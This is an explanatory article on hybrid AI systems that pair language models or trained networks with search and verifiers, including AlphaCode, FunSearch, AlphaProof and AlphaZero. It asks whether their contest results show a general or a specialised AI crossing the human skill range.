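# Hybrid AI systems that pair language models with search or specialized training

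## What a hybrid system is and why its classification matters

A hybrid AI system combines a language model with a program that checks its answers, a procedure that searches through many candidate answers, a symbolic engine that reasons by fixed rules, or specialized training in one domain. The best-known examples come from Google DeepMind. AlphaCode writes programs for coding contests, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof prove theorems like those in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main mathematics contest for school students, and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve look for better algorithms and mathematical constructions. Some of these systems have matched strong human competitors, and forecasters would like to use such results to estimate how fast AI moves through the range of human skill. What they can infer from each result depends on how much the language model contributed and how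 general that model was.

### The parts

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts well which token (a word or a piece of one) comes next in a text. To produce an answer, the network extends a given text, the prompt, one token at a time. The text can be any string of symbols. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained AlphaGeometry's language model only on machine-generated geometry proofs. That network is a language model by construction, but it probably could not summarize a news story.

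*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. Fine-tuning adapts a model by continuing its training on a smaller, more specific dataset, which changes the weights. Prompting describes the task in the input and leaves the weights unchanged. Gemini, Google's main family of models, is a foundation model in this sense, but AlphaGeometry's language model is not.

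Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error. The network acts, a rule assigns a numerical reward to the result, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-reward actions more likely. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) gave AlphaProof a reward of −1 for every step in a proof, so a short proof earns a higher total than a long one. The method needs a reliable way to judge success, because the network will learn whatever is rewarded.

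In most hybrid systems, that judge is a verifier, a program that checks or scores a proposal without human judgement. Verifiers differ a good deal in reliability. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language and proof assistant that checks every step, so a proof that Lean accepts follows from the axioms, though the formal statement may not mean the same as the original problem. Passing a set of test cases guarantees much less about a computer program. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) found that existing datasets of programming problems had false positive rates of 30–60%, where a false positive is a wrong program that passes every test. They reduced the rate to 4% in their own dataset by generating extra tests.

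The underlying model is the language model inside a hybrid system, the part that proposes proofs or programs. The harness is the code around it, which supplies tools and context and decides what the model tries next.

### The loop

Most of these systems run some version of a loop in which the underlying model generates candidates, a verifier checks them, and the harness selects which ones to build on. In some systems, the model also learns from the candidates that passed.

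FunSearch is the easiest example of this. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to problems whose solutions are easy to evaluate but hard to find. One of them, the cap set problem, has a version small enough to work through on paper. It uses the 27 possible lists of three digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three lists clash if, in every position, their digits add up to a multiple of 3. The task is to collect as many lists as possible without any three clashing.

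In FunSearch, the language model writes only a short function that assigns a priority to each list. A person writes the fixed skeleton that builds the collection, starting with an empty one and repeatedly adding the highest-priority list that causes no clash. If the starting function gives every list the same priority and the skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, the final collection is the eight lists that contain only 0s and 1s, and the verifier records a score of 8.

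The harness now puts this function in a prompt for the language model to improve. Suppose the first reply refers to a fourth digit, which doesn't exist, so the program crashes and the harness discards it. A second reply ranks lists with many 2s higher and also scores 8, the same as the current function. A third puts first every list whose last digit equals the remainder when the sum of the squares of the first two digits is divided by 3. Exactly nine lists qualify and no three of them clash, so the score rises to 9, the maximum for lists of this length. The harness stores this function and will tend to reuse it in later prompts because of its high score.

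The language model's weights are the same after the third reply as before the first, and all the progress is in the store of programs. Real runs are much larger (Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew on the order of a million samples) but have the same structure. So does AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives the system's controller in six lines of code: pick a parent program and some others for inspiration, build a prompt, generate an edit, apply the edit, run the evaluator, and store the result. A later paper, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), applies AlphaEvolve to mathematical problems. It reduces the system to a generator and an evaluator, and notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator.

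The other systems vary this pattern. AlphaCode makes a single pass in which it generates many programs, drops those that fail the problem's example tests, groups the rest into clusters, and submits at most ten. In AlphaGeometry, the symbolic engine does most of the reasoning. It deduces everything it can from the givens, and the language model suggests an extra point to draw only when the engine gets stuck. The engine then tries again.

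AlphaProof adds the learning step. When its search finds a proof or disproof that Lean accepts, the network trains on that result, so its weights change between one batch of problems and the next. This matters for classification because learning inside the loop produces a network shaped by one domain, whereas a system that only selects leaves its foundation model unchanged and still usable for unrelated work.

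### The systems side by side

The table includes both AlphaGeometry and AlphaGeometry 2 because the second version was used alongside AlphaProof at the 2024 IMO. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes its wider problem language, faster engine and new search method. The table gives the year each system first became public.

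| System | Year | Task | Underlying model | Verifier | Weights trained for the task? | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | 2022 | Programming contests | Transformer networks pre-trained on public GitHub code | Example tests in the problem statement | Yes, fine-tuned on contest problems | Li and colleagues |
| FunSearch | 2023 | Open problems in combinatorics; packing heuristics | Codey, a coding model built on Google's PaLM 2 | Scoring function written for each problem | No | Romera-Paredes and colleagues |
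| AlphaGeometry | 2024 | Olympiad geometry | Small-domain language model trained from scratch | Symbolic deduction engine | Yes, on 100 million synthetic proofs | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | Olympiad geometry | Language model with Gemini architecture | Faster symbolic deduction engine | Yes, on a synthetic dataset about ten times larger | Chervonyi and colleagues |
| AlphaProof | 2024 | Formal proofs of competition problems | 3-billion-parameter network pre-trained on code and mathematics | Lean | Yes, by fine-tuning on human proofs and then reinforcement learning | Hubert and colleagues |
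| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | Algorithms, open mathematical problems, computing infrastructure | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro | Evaluation function supplied by the user | None reported | Novikov and colleagues |

"Gemini" means different things in the rows for AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve sends its prompts to general Gemini models. For AlphaGeometry 2, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes a language model "based on Gemini and trained from scratch" on synthetic data, so it shares a design with the general model but lacks its broad knowledge. AlphaProof uses a Gemini model in a supporting role. That model was fine-tuned to translate ordinary-language problems into Lean, and it translated about a million of them for the much smaller proof network to practise on.

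### Crossing the human range

The human range on a task is the span of performance from a stated beginner level to the best human. AI Impacts, a research project that collects historical evidence on AI progress, puts the range for chess at ratings from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion in *The range of human intelligence*. The bottom of the range is a choice, because some people cannot perform a given task at all. Crossing time is the time between AI reaching the bottom of the range and passing the top.

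People care about crossing times because of an old disagreement over how wide the human range is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is tiny on the full scale of possible minds. If he is right, AI should pass from mediocre to brilliant very quickly. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a forum discussion, explains that the width of the range determines how long people have between economically important AI and AI dangerous enough to threaten human existence.

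Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, responded by pointing to the history of chess programs, which spent about four decades beating better and better players. Grace argued that if narrow AI generally crosses the human range slowly, general AI will probably also take a while to get from minimally competent work to the level of an AI researcher. A bundle of narrow skills that each improve gradually, at different times, should not produce a sudden jump in general performance.

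How long Go programs took to cross the human performance range depends on the starting level. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that they went from never having won a professional game to beating the champion Lee Sedol within six months. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) starts at beginner level instead and finds that the crossing took more than 30 years.

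It also depends on which past cases one groups with the new case, which forecasters call its reference class. This choice can outweigh every other factor. AI Impacts gives around 50 years for chess, but its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives 3 years for going from untrained to trained human performance at classifying images. Most of the early examples were board games, and *The range of human intelligence* acknowledges that slow crossings may be less common elsewhere. A draft note on the same page adds that past crossing rates are less informative if future progress happens in a substantially different way.

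Grace saw this problem too, and listed reasons why general AI might break the pattern. Hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess and Go, whereas better algorithms or more training data might drive general AI. Human-like methods might also gain more from added computing power. Chess programs gained only 30–60 rating points with each doubling of hardware, while Grace calculated, admittedly very roughly, that humans gain about 300 points with each doubling of brain size. She left both possibilities open.

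Hybrid systems complicate the choice of reference class. A specialist is built or trained for one domain and needs new engineering or training for any other. A generalist uses the same weights for many unrelated tasks and needs little work to add another. Every chess program in Grace's history was a specialist, so at least the dates at both ends of the crossing belonged to the same kind of system.

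On the 2024 IMO problems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of the gold-medal threshold that 58 of the 609 contestants reached. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants get two sessions of 4.5 hours. If a forecaster classifies the pair as a specialist, the result, like those in chess, shows how far a dedicated team can push a purpose-built system in a domain where a computer can check the answers. Classifying the pair as a generalist would instead suggest that broadly capable AI had come close to the top of a very hard human contest and might do the same in other fields without much extra work. That is a far stronger claim, and the training column of the table gives it little support.

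Mixing general models with purpose-built systems distorts the crossing time, which runs from when AI reaches beginner level to when it passes the best humans. If a general model sets the first date and a purpose-built prover sets the second, the interval doesn't measure the progress of any actual system.

A forecaster could also make the opposite mistake and exclude every system with a verifier attached. That would leave out AlphaEvolve, whose proposals come from general Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the team set up most of its experiments on more than 50 open mathematical problems in a matter of hours, and that the system improved on the best known solution in about 20% of cases. New tasks therefore took little work to set up, as one would expect of a generalist. But AlphaEvolve can only work where a program can score the answer, which rules out most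 of what people do for a living. It also isn't obvious how much of its performance comes from Gemini and how much from the harness, which selects the better programs. The cleanest way to find out is a matched-model comparison, which keeps the underlying model fixed and changes only the harness.

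## Tree search with trained networks in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and what a language model replaces

DeepMind's Go programs allow a similar comparison, because their developers rated the same neural network with and without search. The programs contain no language model, but they established the design that several later hybrids use, in which a trained network proposes moves and a search procedure tries them out. AlphaProof uses a version of this method in which the moves are steps in a Lean proof.

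### The policy network and the value network

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A game lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal options at each move, so there are roughly 10^360 possible games, far too many for any program to search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, which makes the problem manageable with two neural networks. The policy network assigns a probability to every legal move, so the search can concentrate on a few of them. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop after some moves instead of playing every line to the end.

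The policy network learned from about 30 million positions in games people played on an online server. In positions it had not seen before, it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a stronger version, playing it against earlier copies of itself, and this version won more than 80% of its games against the original. However, the full program played better when the original network chose which moves to search. The team guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, which helps a search, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move.

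AlphaGo's value network was first trained on whole human games, and it memorized their results because successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team nearly eliminated this gap by training the network on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. AlphaGo also evaluated positions with rollouts, in which a fast, crude policy plays the game out to the end, and it gave the rollout and value network estimates equal weight.

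### How the search picks a move

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of positions with the current position at its root. The search is simplest in AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, which dropped rollouts and merged the policy and value networks into one.

Each simulation starts at the root and follows the tree, choosing one move at every position, until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates this position once, returning a probability for every move there and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The search adds the position to the tree and goes back up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and updating that move's average value. After a set number of simulations, 1,600 in AlphaGo Zero's training games, the program uses the visit counts at the root to choose its move. In a match, it plays the most visited move.

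The rule for choosing moves inside the tree is a variant of PUCT, short for "predictor plus upper confidence bound applied to trees". At position $s$ it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the simulations that went through move $a$, seen from the side of the player to move. $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network assigned to the move before the search, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has visited the move so far. The sum over every legal move $b$ counts all visits to moves from this position. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores. AlphaGo used 5, but using 1 makes the arithmetic easier.

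Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has tried them 16 times in all, so the square root is 4.

| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20 | 0.10 |

The search picks B, although the network preferred A. Suppose this simulation runs into a strong reply and returns a value of −0.4. B's average falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and its visit count rises to 6, which lowers its total to 0.28. A now leads with 0.32, so the next simulation tries A. Move C looks bad, but as long as it has only one visit, its bonus grows with the square root of the total visit count and would reach 0.5 by the hundredth visit. A low probability from the network therefore postpones a move without ruling it out.

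### Training a network on its own search

AlphaGo first learned from human play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and only the rules. Its training relies on search usually producing better move probabilities than the network alone. In the example, the network began with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for moves A, B and C. After 17 simulations, the visit counts are 10, 6 and 1, or shares of 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06. The search has shifted some weight from C to B, and training pushes the network toward giving those shares before any search when it sees a similar position.

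For each position in a self-play game, the program stores the search's shares and, once the game is over, the result. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The result $z$ is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if they lost, and $v$ is the network's prediction of that result. The vector $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the search's shares, and $\mathbf{p}$ holds the network's own probabilities. The middle term multiplies each share by the logarithm of the matching probability, adds up the products and reverses the sign, so it is smallest when the two vectors agree. The last term discourages large weights, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $c$ is a small constant unrelated to the one in PUCT. If the player to move won the example game and the network had predicted 0.2,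 the first term is 0.64. The middle term is 0.861, and its minimum for these shares is 0.846, so the network can improve its move probabilities in this position only slightly but its prediction of the winner much more.

Training a model to produce directly what a search found with more computation is a form of distillation. After one round, the network plays without search a bit more like the old network did with search. The next search starts from better estimates, makes fewer visits to bad moves and judges positions more accurately, so it usually finds still better moves, which become the next training targets. Game results provide a check on the network's estimates, because the rules determine the winner independently of them. The cycle should stall once search no longer improves on the network's initial output.

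A round of training may not improve the network. AlphaGo Zero therefore let a new network take over generating training games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the current best. Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped this safeguard and still reached similar strength in every independent run.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version 100–0. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network (54% against 49%), but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

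### How much of the strength came from search

The Elo scale rates players by their results against one another, and a gap of 200 points means the stronger player should win about 75% of games. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues entered the fully trained network in a tournament without search, so it played the move it gave the highest probability. It reached a rating of 3,055, while the same network with search, at five seconds a move, reached 5,185.

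It's safe to conclude that search made an enormous difference, but the gap of 2,130 points is not a reliable measure of its size. Taken literally, the gap gives the searching version odds of more than 100,000 to 1 in a single game. Ratings from games among related programs come out too high, as the paper acknowledges. The team included the matches against Fan Hui, the European champion, and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players, but the top of the scale is still far above any human reference point.

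Even without looking a single move ahead, AlphaGo Zero's network came within 100 points of AlphaGo Fan, which was rated 3,144. AlphaGo Fan was the version that beat Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, searching on 176 graphics processors. The network's strength comes partly from a better design, but much of the rest must come from training on millions of searched games. The network keeps what it learned from those games when search is switched off during play, so the 2,130-point difference measures only what search adds during play to a network already trained with it.

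The contributions of the network and the search are easier to separate in the original AlphaGo, because its policy network learned from human games, without search. Silver and colleagues rated the policy network alone at 1,517, and a search that used rollouts and simple hand-made patterns, with neither of the deep networks, at 1,457. Guiding that search with the policy network raised the rating to 2,416, and adding the value network raised it to 2,890. So search added about 900 points to the policy network, and the policy network added about 960 to the search. Both figures are correct, but they largely measure the same gain, which exists only when the two work together. Any attempt to calculate what percentage of a hybrid's performance comes from the model will face the same overlap.

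### One algorithm and three sets of weights

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that it won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and won 91% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo. In Go, it won 61% of its games against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, even though, unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not exploit the symmetry of the board. The team used the same algorithm, network design and settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration and the schedule for the size of training steps.

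AlphaZero can be called a generalist if the claim is about its algorithm. Stockfish evaluated positions with features that experts had refined by hand over many years, and hardly any of that work would help with shogi. AlphaZero needed the rules, a way to encode the board and the moves, and 9 hours of training for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. These short training times depended on 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to generate the games.

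The team trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random weights each time, so nothing it learned about chess helped it with shogi. The chess network can't take in a shogi position because the two networks use different formats. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the chess network reads 119 layers of information on an 8 × 8 board and chooses among 4,672 encoded moves, while the shogi network reads 362 layers on a 9 × 9 board and chooses among 11,259. A person who learns shogi after chess, by contrast, can reuse some of what they know about forks, sacrifices and king safety, and can still play chess afterwards.

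AlphaZero is better described as a general method for producing specialists than as a generalist, which would use the same weights for all its tasks. The method also applies less widely than the word "general" suggests, because its search needs a perfect simulator of what follows from each move. Most work outside board games has no such simulator, although DeepMind's AlphaTensor later met this requirement for one mathematical problem by turning the search for faster matrix multiplication into a single-player game.

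By AI Impacts' count, Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to the top. AlphaGo Zero took a day and a half to get from random play to surpassing the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. This shows how quickly a finished algorithm can produce a new specialized system once somebody has encoded the domain, but it isn't evidence that a system good at one thing will soon be good at others.

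### What changes when a language model proposes the moves

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve make the clearest contrast, since they leave the weights of their language models alone.

| | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | FunSearch and AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | The rules of the game | Text and code from the language model's training |
| Possible actions | A fixed list: 362 in Go, 4,672 in chess, 11,259 in shogi | Any program or edit that the model can write |
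| Reward | The result of a finished game under the rules | The score from an evaluation function that someone wrote for the problem |
| Rebuilt for a new domain | Simulator, encoding of positions and moves, all the weights | Evaluation function, starting program, prompt |
| Without search | AlphaGo Zero drops from 5,185 to 3,055 Elo | No common scale; the model's first attempt is all that remains |

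The language model is needed mainly because there are too many possible programs to list. PUCT keeps a probability and a visit count for every legal move, and it eventually tries even the moves that the network rates as unlikely. This is easy in Go, which has at most 362 moves. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens, and almost none of them is a working program. The language model replaces the policy network by sampling a handful of plausible candidates, and the search never considers a program that the model doesn't sample.

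Systems that pair a language model with search can't start from nothing the way AlphaGo Zero did. Two Go players who place stones at random still finish the game, and one of them wins, so there is something to learn from the first game. Random text would score zero almost every time. The language model's knowledge lets the search find candidates whose scores differ.

FunSearch has no counterpart to the value network because it can run each program and get its actual score. A Go program must estimate who is winning because the game's outcome is still a hundred moves away.

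PUCT is now also used in program search. TTT-Discover, a recent discovery system, treats earlier programs as positions in a tree and uses a PUCT-style rule to choose which one the language model should modify next. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) separated this search and that of OpenEvolve, an evolutionary system similar to AlphaEvolve, into components and added them back one at a time. They tested 30 harnesses on 12 combinations of model and mathematical problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. Tree search helped on some problems, particularly one about placing points so that no three of them form a small triangle. No harness was reliably the best, and the elaborate OpenEvolve variants generally ranked below simpler ones.

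This experiment can't fill in the missing number in the table's last row, because its baseline also searches. In each round, the baseline has the model modify the best program found so far, and with the smaller models it runs for 100 rounds. Gupta and colleagues therefore measured how much a cleverer choice of parent program improves on a greedy one, which is a much smaller change than removing search. Removing search would also reduce performance more in a system like FunSearch than it did in Go. FunSearch's language model never trains on what the search finds, so without the loop and its store of programs, the system has only its first prompt to work from. AlphaGo Zero's network, by contrast, still plays at roughly the level of the program that beat Fan Hui when used without search.

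## AlphaProof and reinforcement learning on formal proofs

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to mathematics, with steps in a proof as the moves and Lean in place of the rules of the game.

### Goals and tactics

A Lean proof starts with a goal, which is the statement to prove, and some hypotheses, which are the facts available. A tactic is a command that changes this state. It can finish a goal, replace it with another or split it into several. The following proof shows that if P and Q are both true, then so are Q and P:

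```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The top line states the theorem. P and Q are any two propositions, `h` is the hypothesis that both hold, and Q ∧ P is the goal. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into Q and P. The next line proves Q with the right half of `h`, and the last line proves P with the left half. As they run, the tactics build a full logical derivation. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks this derivation at the end, so a faulty tactic can't get a false proof accepted.

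Some tactics do far more than these. The tactic `simp`, which simplifies a goal using known facts, proves the same theorem in one step. Hubert and colleagues published an AlphaProof proof of Problem 2 from the 2020 IMO that uses just two tactics. Contestants had to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is less than 1 when a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and the four numbers add up to 1. AlphaProof's first tactic applies an inequality about weighted averages from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, to show that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². The second passes the remaining algebra to `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure for polynomial inequalities, along with a few helpful expressions. The network found this approach, but Mathlib's contributors had already automated much of the work.

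### Teaching the network Lean

The proof network takes the current hypotheses and goals as text input. It outputs suggested tactics and an estimate of how many steps the proof still needs, which correspond to AlphaZero's policy and value.

Hubert and colleagues first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematics, making roughly 50 passes over the data. They left out all Lean code, partly to keep formal proofs of the test problems out of the data. The network then learned Lean from about 300,000 examples in Mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a person used there. This stage took only about 10 TPU days. A TPU day is one day of computing on one tensor processing unit, Google's specialized chip for neural networks.

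In the next stage, the prover needed many different statements to practise on, unlike a Go program, which can start every game from the same empty board. The team had only about 3,500 suitable statements that people had written in Lean, so they turned to autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language.

Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and the team used these translations to fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model then translated problems that already had a correct Lean version, and a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove each translation equivalent to the correct version. Successful translations became new training examples, and the set grew to about 70,000. The finished translator correctly translated 60% of 50 representative IMO problems on a single attempt, but only a third of those in combinatorics, the mathematics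 of counting and arrangements.

The translator produced some 80 million Lean statements from about a million problems, including several versions of each problem. Many of these must have been wrong, but AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. Autoformalization used about 100,000 TPU days, compared with 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning.

### Searching through tactics

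The search uses a version of AlphaGo Zero's PUCT rule to choose which branch to explore. When it reaches a new proof state, the network generates six tactics and Lean runs them. The search discards any that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. It assigns each tactic a value of 0.99^(*T*−1), where *T* is the estimated number of steps that remain. A tactic with one step remaining gets a value of 1, and one with 21 steps remaining gets about 0.82.

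A tactic can contain almost any text, so the search can't try every option. The network first suggests six tactics at a state, and the search requests six more only after visiting that state many times, about 2,150 under the settings Hubert and colleagues published. At most states, the search never gets past the first six, so it depends heavily on the network including a useful tactic among them.

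When a tactic splits a goal, AlphaProof must prove every part, whereas a Go player needs to find only one good move. Its search therefore concentrates on the part that looks hardest, since work on the easier parts is wasted if the hardest can't be proved. It also measures a proof's length by its longest branch. The three-tactic proof above counts as two steps, because each half needs only one more tactic after the split. Hubert and colleagues chose this measure over the total number of tactics because it encourages splits into parts of similar difficulty.

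### The main reinforcement learning

During the main training, a scheduling program hands out statements and decides at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove each one. It favours new statements and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. It also allows more search after failures, from 250 simulations on the first attempt to up to 16,000 on later ones.

When Lean accepts a proof or disproof, the network trains on the tactics in it. AlphaGo Zero could learn from every game, but AlphaProof learns nothing from a failed attempt, so it needs statements easy enough to solve at its current level. The 80 million translations cover a wide range of difficulty.

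Training made the search much more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 simulations each, which earlier versions could not do even with far more search. As in AlphaGo Zero, the network had learned to suggest early on the steps that previously took a search to find.

### Training on variants of one problem

If an ordinary search fails, AlphaProof can train further on variants of the problem, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. A Gemini model writes the variants, guided by examples from 791 problem–variant pairs. They include special cases, generalizations, possible intermediate results and analogous problems. Another program systematically changes the hypotheses and goals. The system then generates more variants from the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands.

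Problem 1 of the 2024 IMO shows why this might help. Contestants had to find every real number α for which ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊*n*α⌋ is a multiple of *n* for every positive whole number *n*, where ⌊*x*⌋ means *x* rounded down. A simple variant would assume that α is a whole number. For *n* = 2 the sum is then 3α, which is even only if α is even, and it's easy to check that every even α works. The full problem has the same answer, but its proof also has to rule out every α that isn't a whole number.

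AlphaProof then trains a copy of the proof network with the same reinforcement learning as before, but only on the original problem and its variants, until Lean accepts a proof of the original or the compute runs out. The paper calls the original network a generalist and the trained copy a specialist, though both can only prove statements in Lean.

### Results and their cost

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had translated into Lean. miniF2F contains high-school competition problems, formal-imo contains 258 non-geometry problems from past IMOs, and PutnamBench-test contains 189 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

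| Method | Average compute per problem | miniF2F-test | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Much of AlphaProof's ability requires little compute. It solves a third of the IMO problems with one chip running for two minutes, and 360,000 times as much compute doesn't quite double that share. On the Putnam problems, even the two-minute version far outperforms DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the strongest earlier system in the paper's comparison, which solved 5.3%.

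The contribution of test-time training is harder to measure. Hubert and colleagues credit it with proofs that more search alone could not find, but their largest search used only a hundredth of the compute of their smaller test-time run. Between 2 TPU minutes and 12 TPU hours, search's solve rate rose by a little over 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. If it had kept rising at that rate up to 500 TPU days, search would have solved about 56% of the IMO problems and 53% of the Putnam problems, two or three percentage points less than test-time training. This extrapolation probably overestimates search, which may never find a proof if the network hardly ever suggests a crucial tactic. A search with equal compute would answer the question, but at an average of 500 TPU days per problem, the 258 IMO problems would take about 129,000 TPU days, more than the whole main training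 run.

The extra compute helped much less in combinatorics than in the other subjects. At the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

Newer Lean systems have produced stronger competition results. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, and Aristotle, which also combines a trained model with tree search, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO.

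### The 2024 olympiad

The team stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the 2024 IMO problems were released. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem because Mathlib lacked many of the concepts needed even to state such problems.

Four of AlphaProof's five problems required an answer as well as a proof. The public Gemini 1.5 Pro model, which could also run Python code, proposed 500 answers for each of these, including the correct one. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

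The table compares the outcome with how contestants did, as described in *alphaproof and the imo*, a post on the blog Lemmata.

| Problem | Subject | Outcome | Contestants who solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof, 2–3 days | Most |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof, 2–3 days | About a third |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | 8 |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2, 19 seconds | Most |
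| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | About a third |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof, 2–3 days | 5 |

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee, gave all four solutions full marks. AlphaProof earned 21 points and AlphaGeometry 2 earned 7. Their total of 28 was a silver-medal score, one point below gold. According to Thomas Hubert's account, relayed in the Lemmata post, the team let AlphaProof run for an extra day because they thought it might be about to prove an intermediate result on Problem 3 worth one point, but it got no further.

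The time allowed makes the medal hard to interpret. Contestants had an average of 90 minutes per problem, while AlphaProof took more than 30 times as long on each one it solved. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard joked that the students would also have solved far more problems in three days. The result shows that the two systems could earn a silver medallist's score, but not that they could do so in the time contestants had. Total compute is a better measure of the effort than days, since adding chips might have shortened the runs, but the paper reports the contest runs only in days.

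The human translation probably mattered less, because in a side experiment the automatic translator also produced correct Lean versions of Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved. Problem 5, about a snail looking for a safe path through a grid of hidden monsters, was much harder to translate, and the experts had not managed it by the end of the first day.

AlphaProof's abilities also differ from a contestant's in ways that a medal doesn't show. It solved a problem that only five contestants solved, but failed on the snail problem, which about a third of contestants solved. The total score therefore depends a good deal on the mix of subjects. The 2024 contest had two combinatorics problems, and the same systems might well have won gold in a year with only one.

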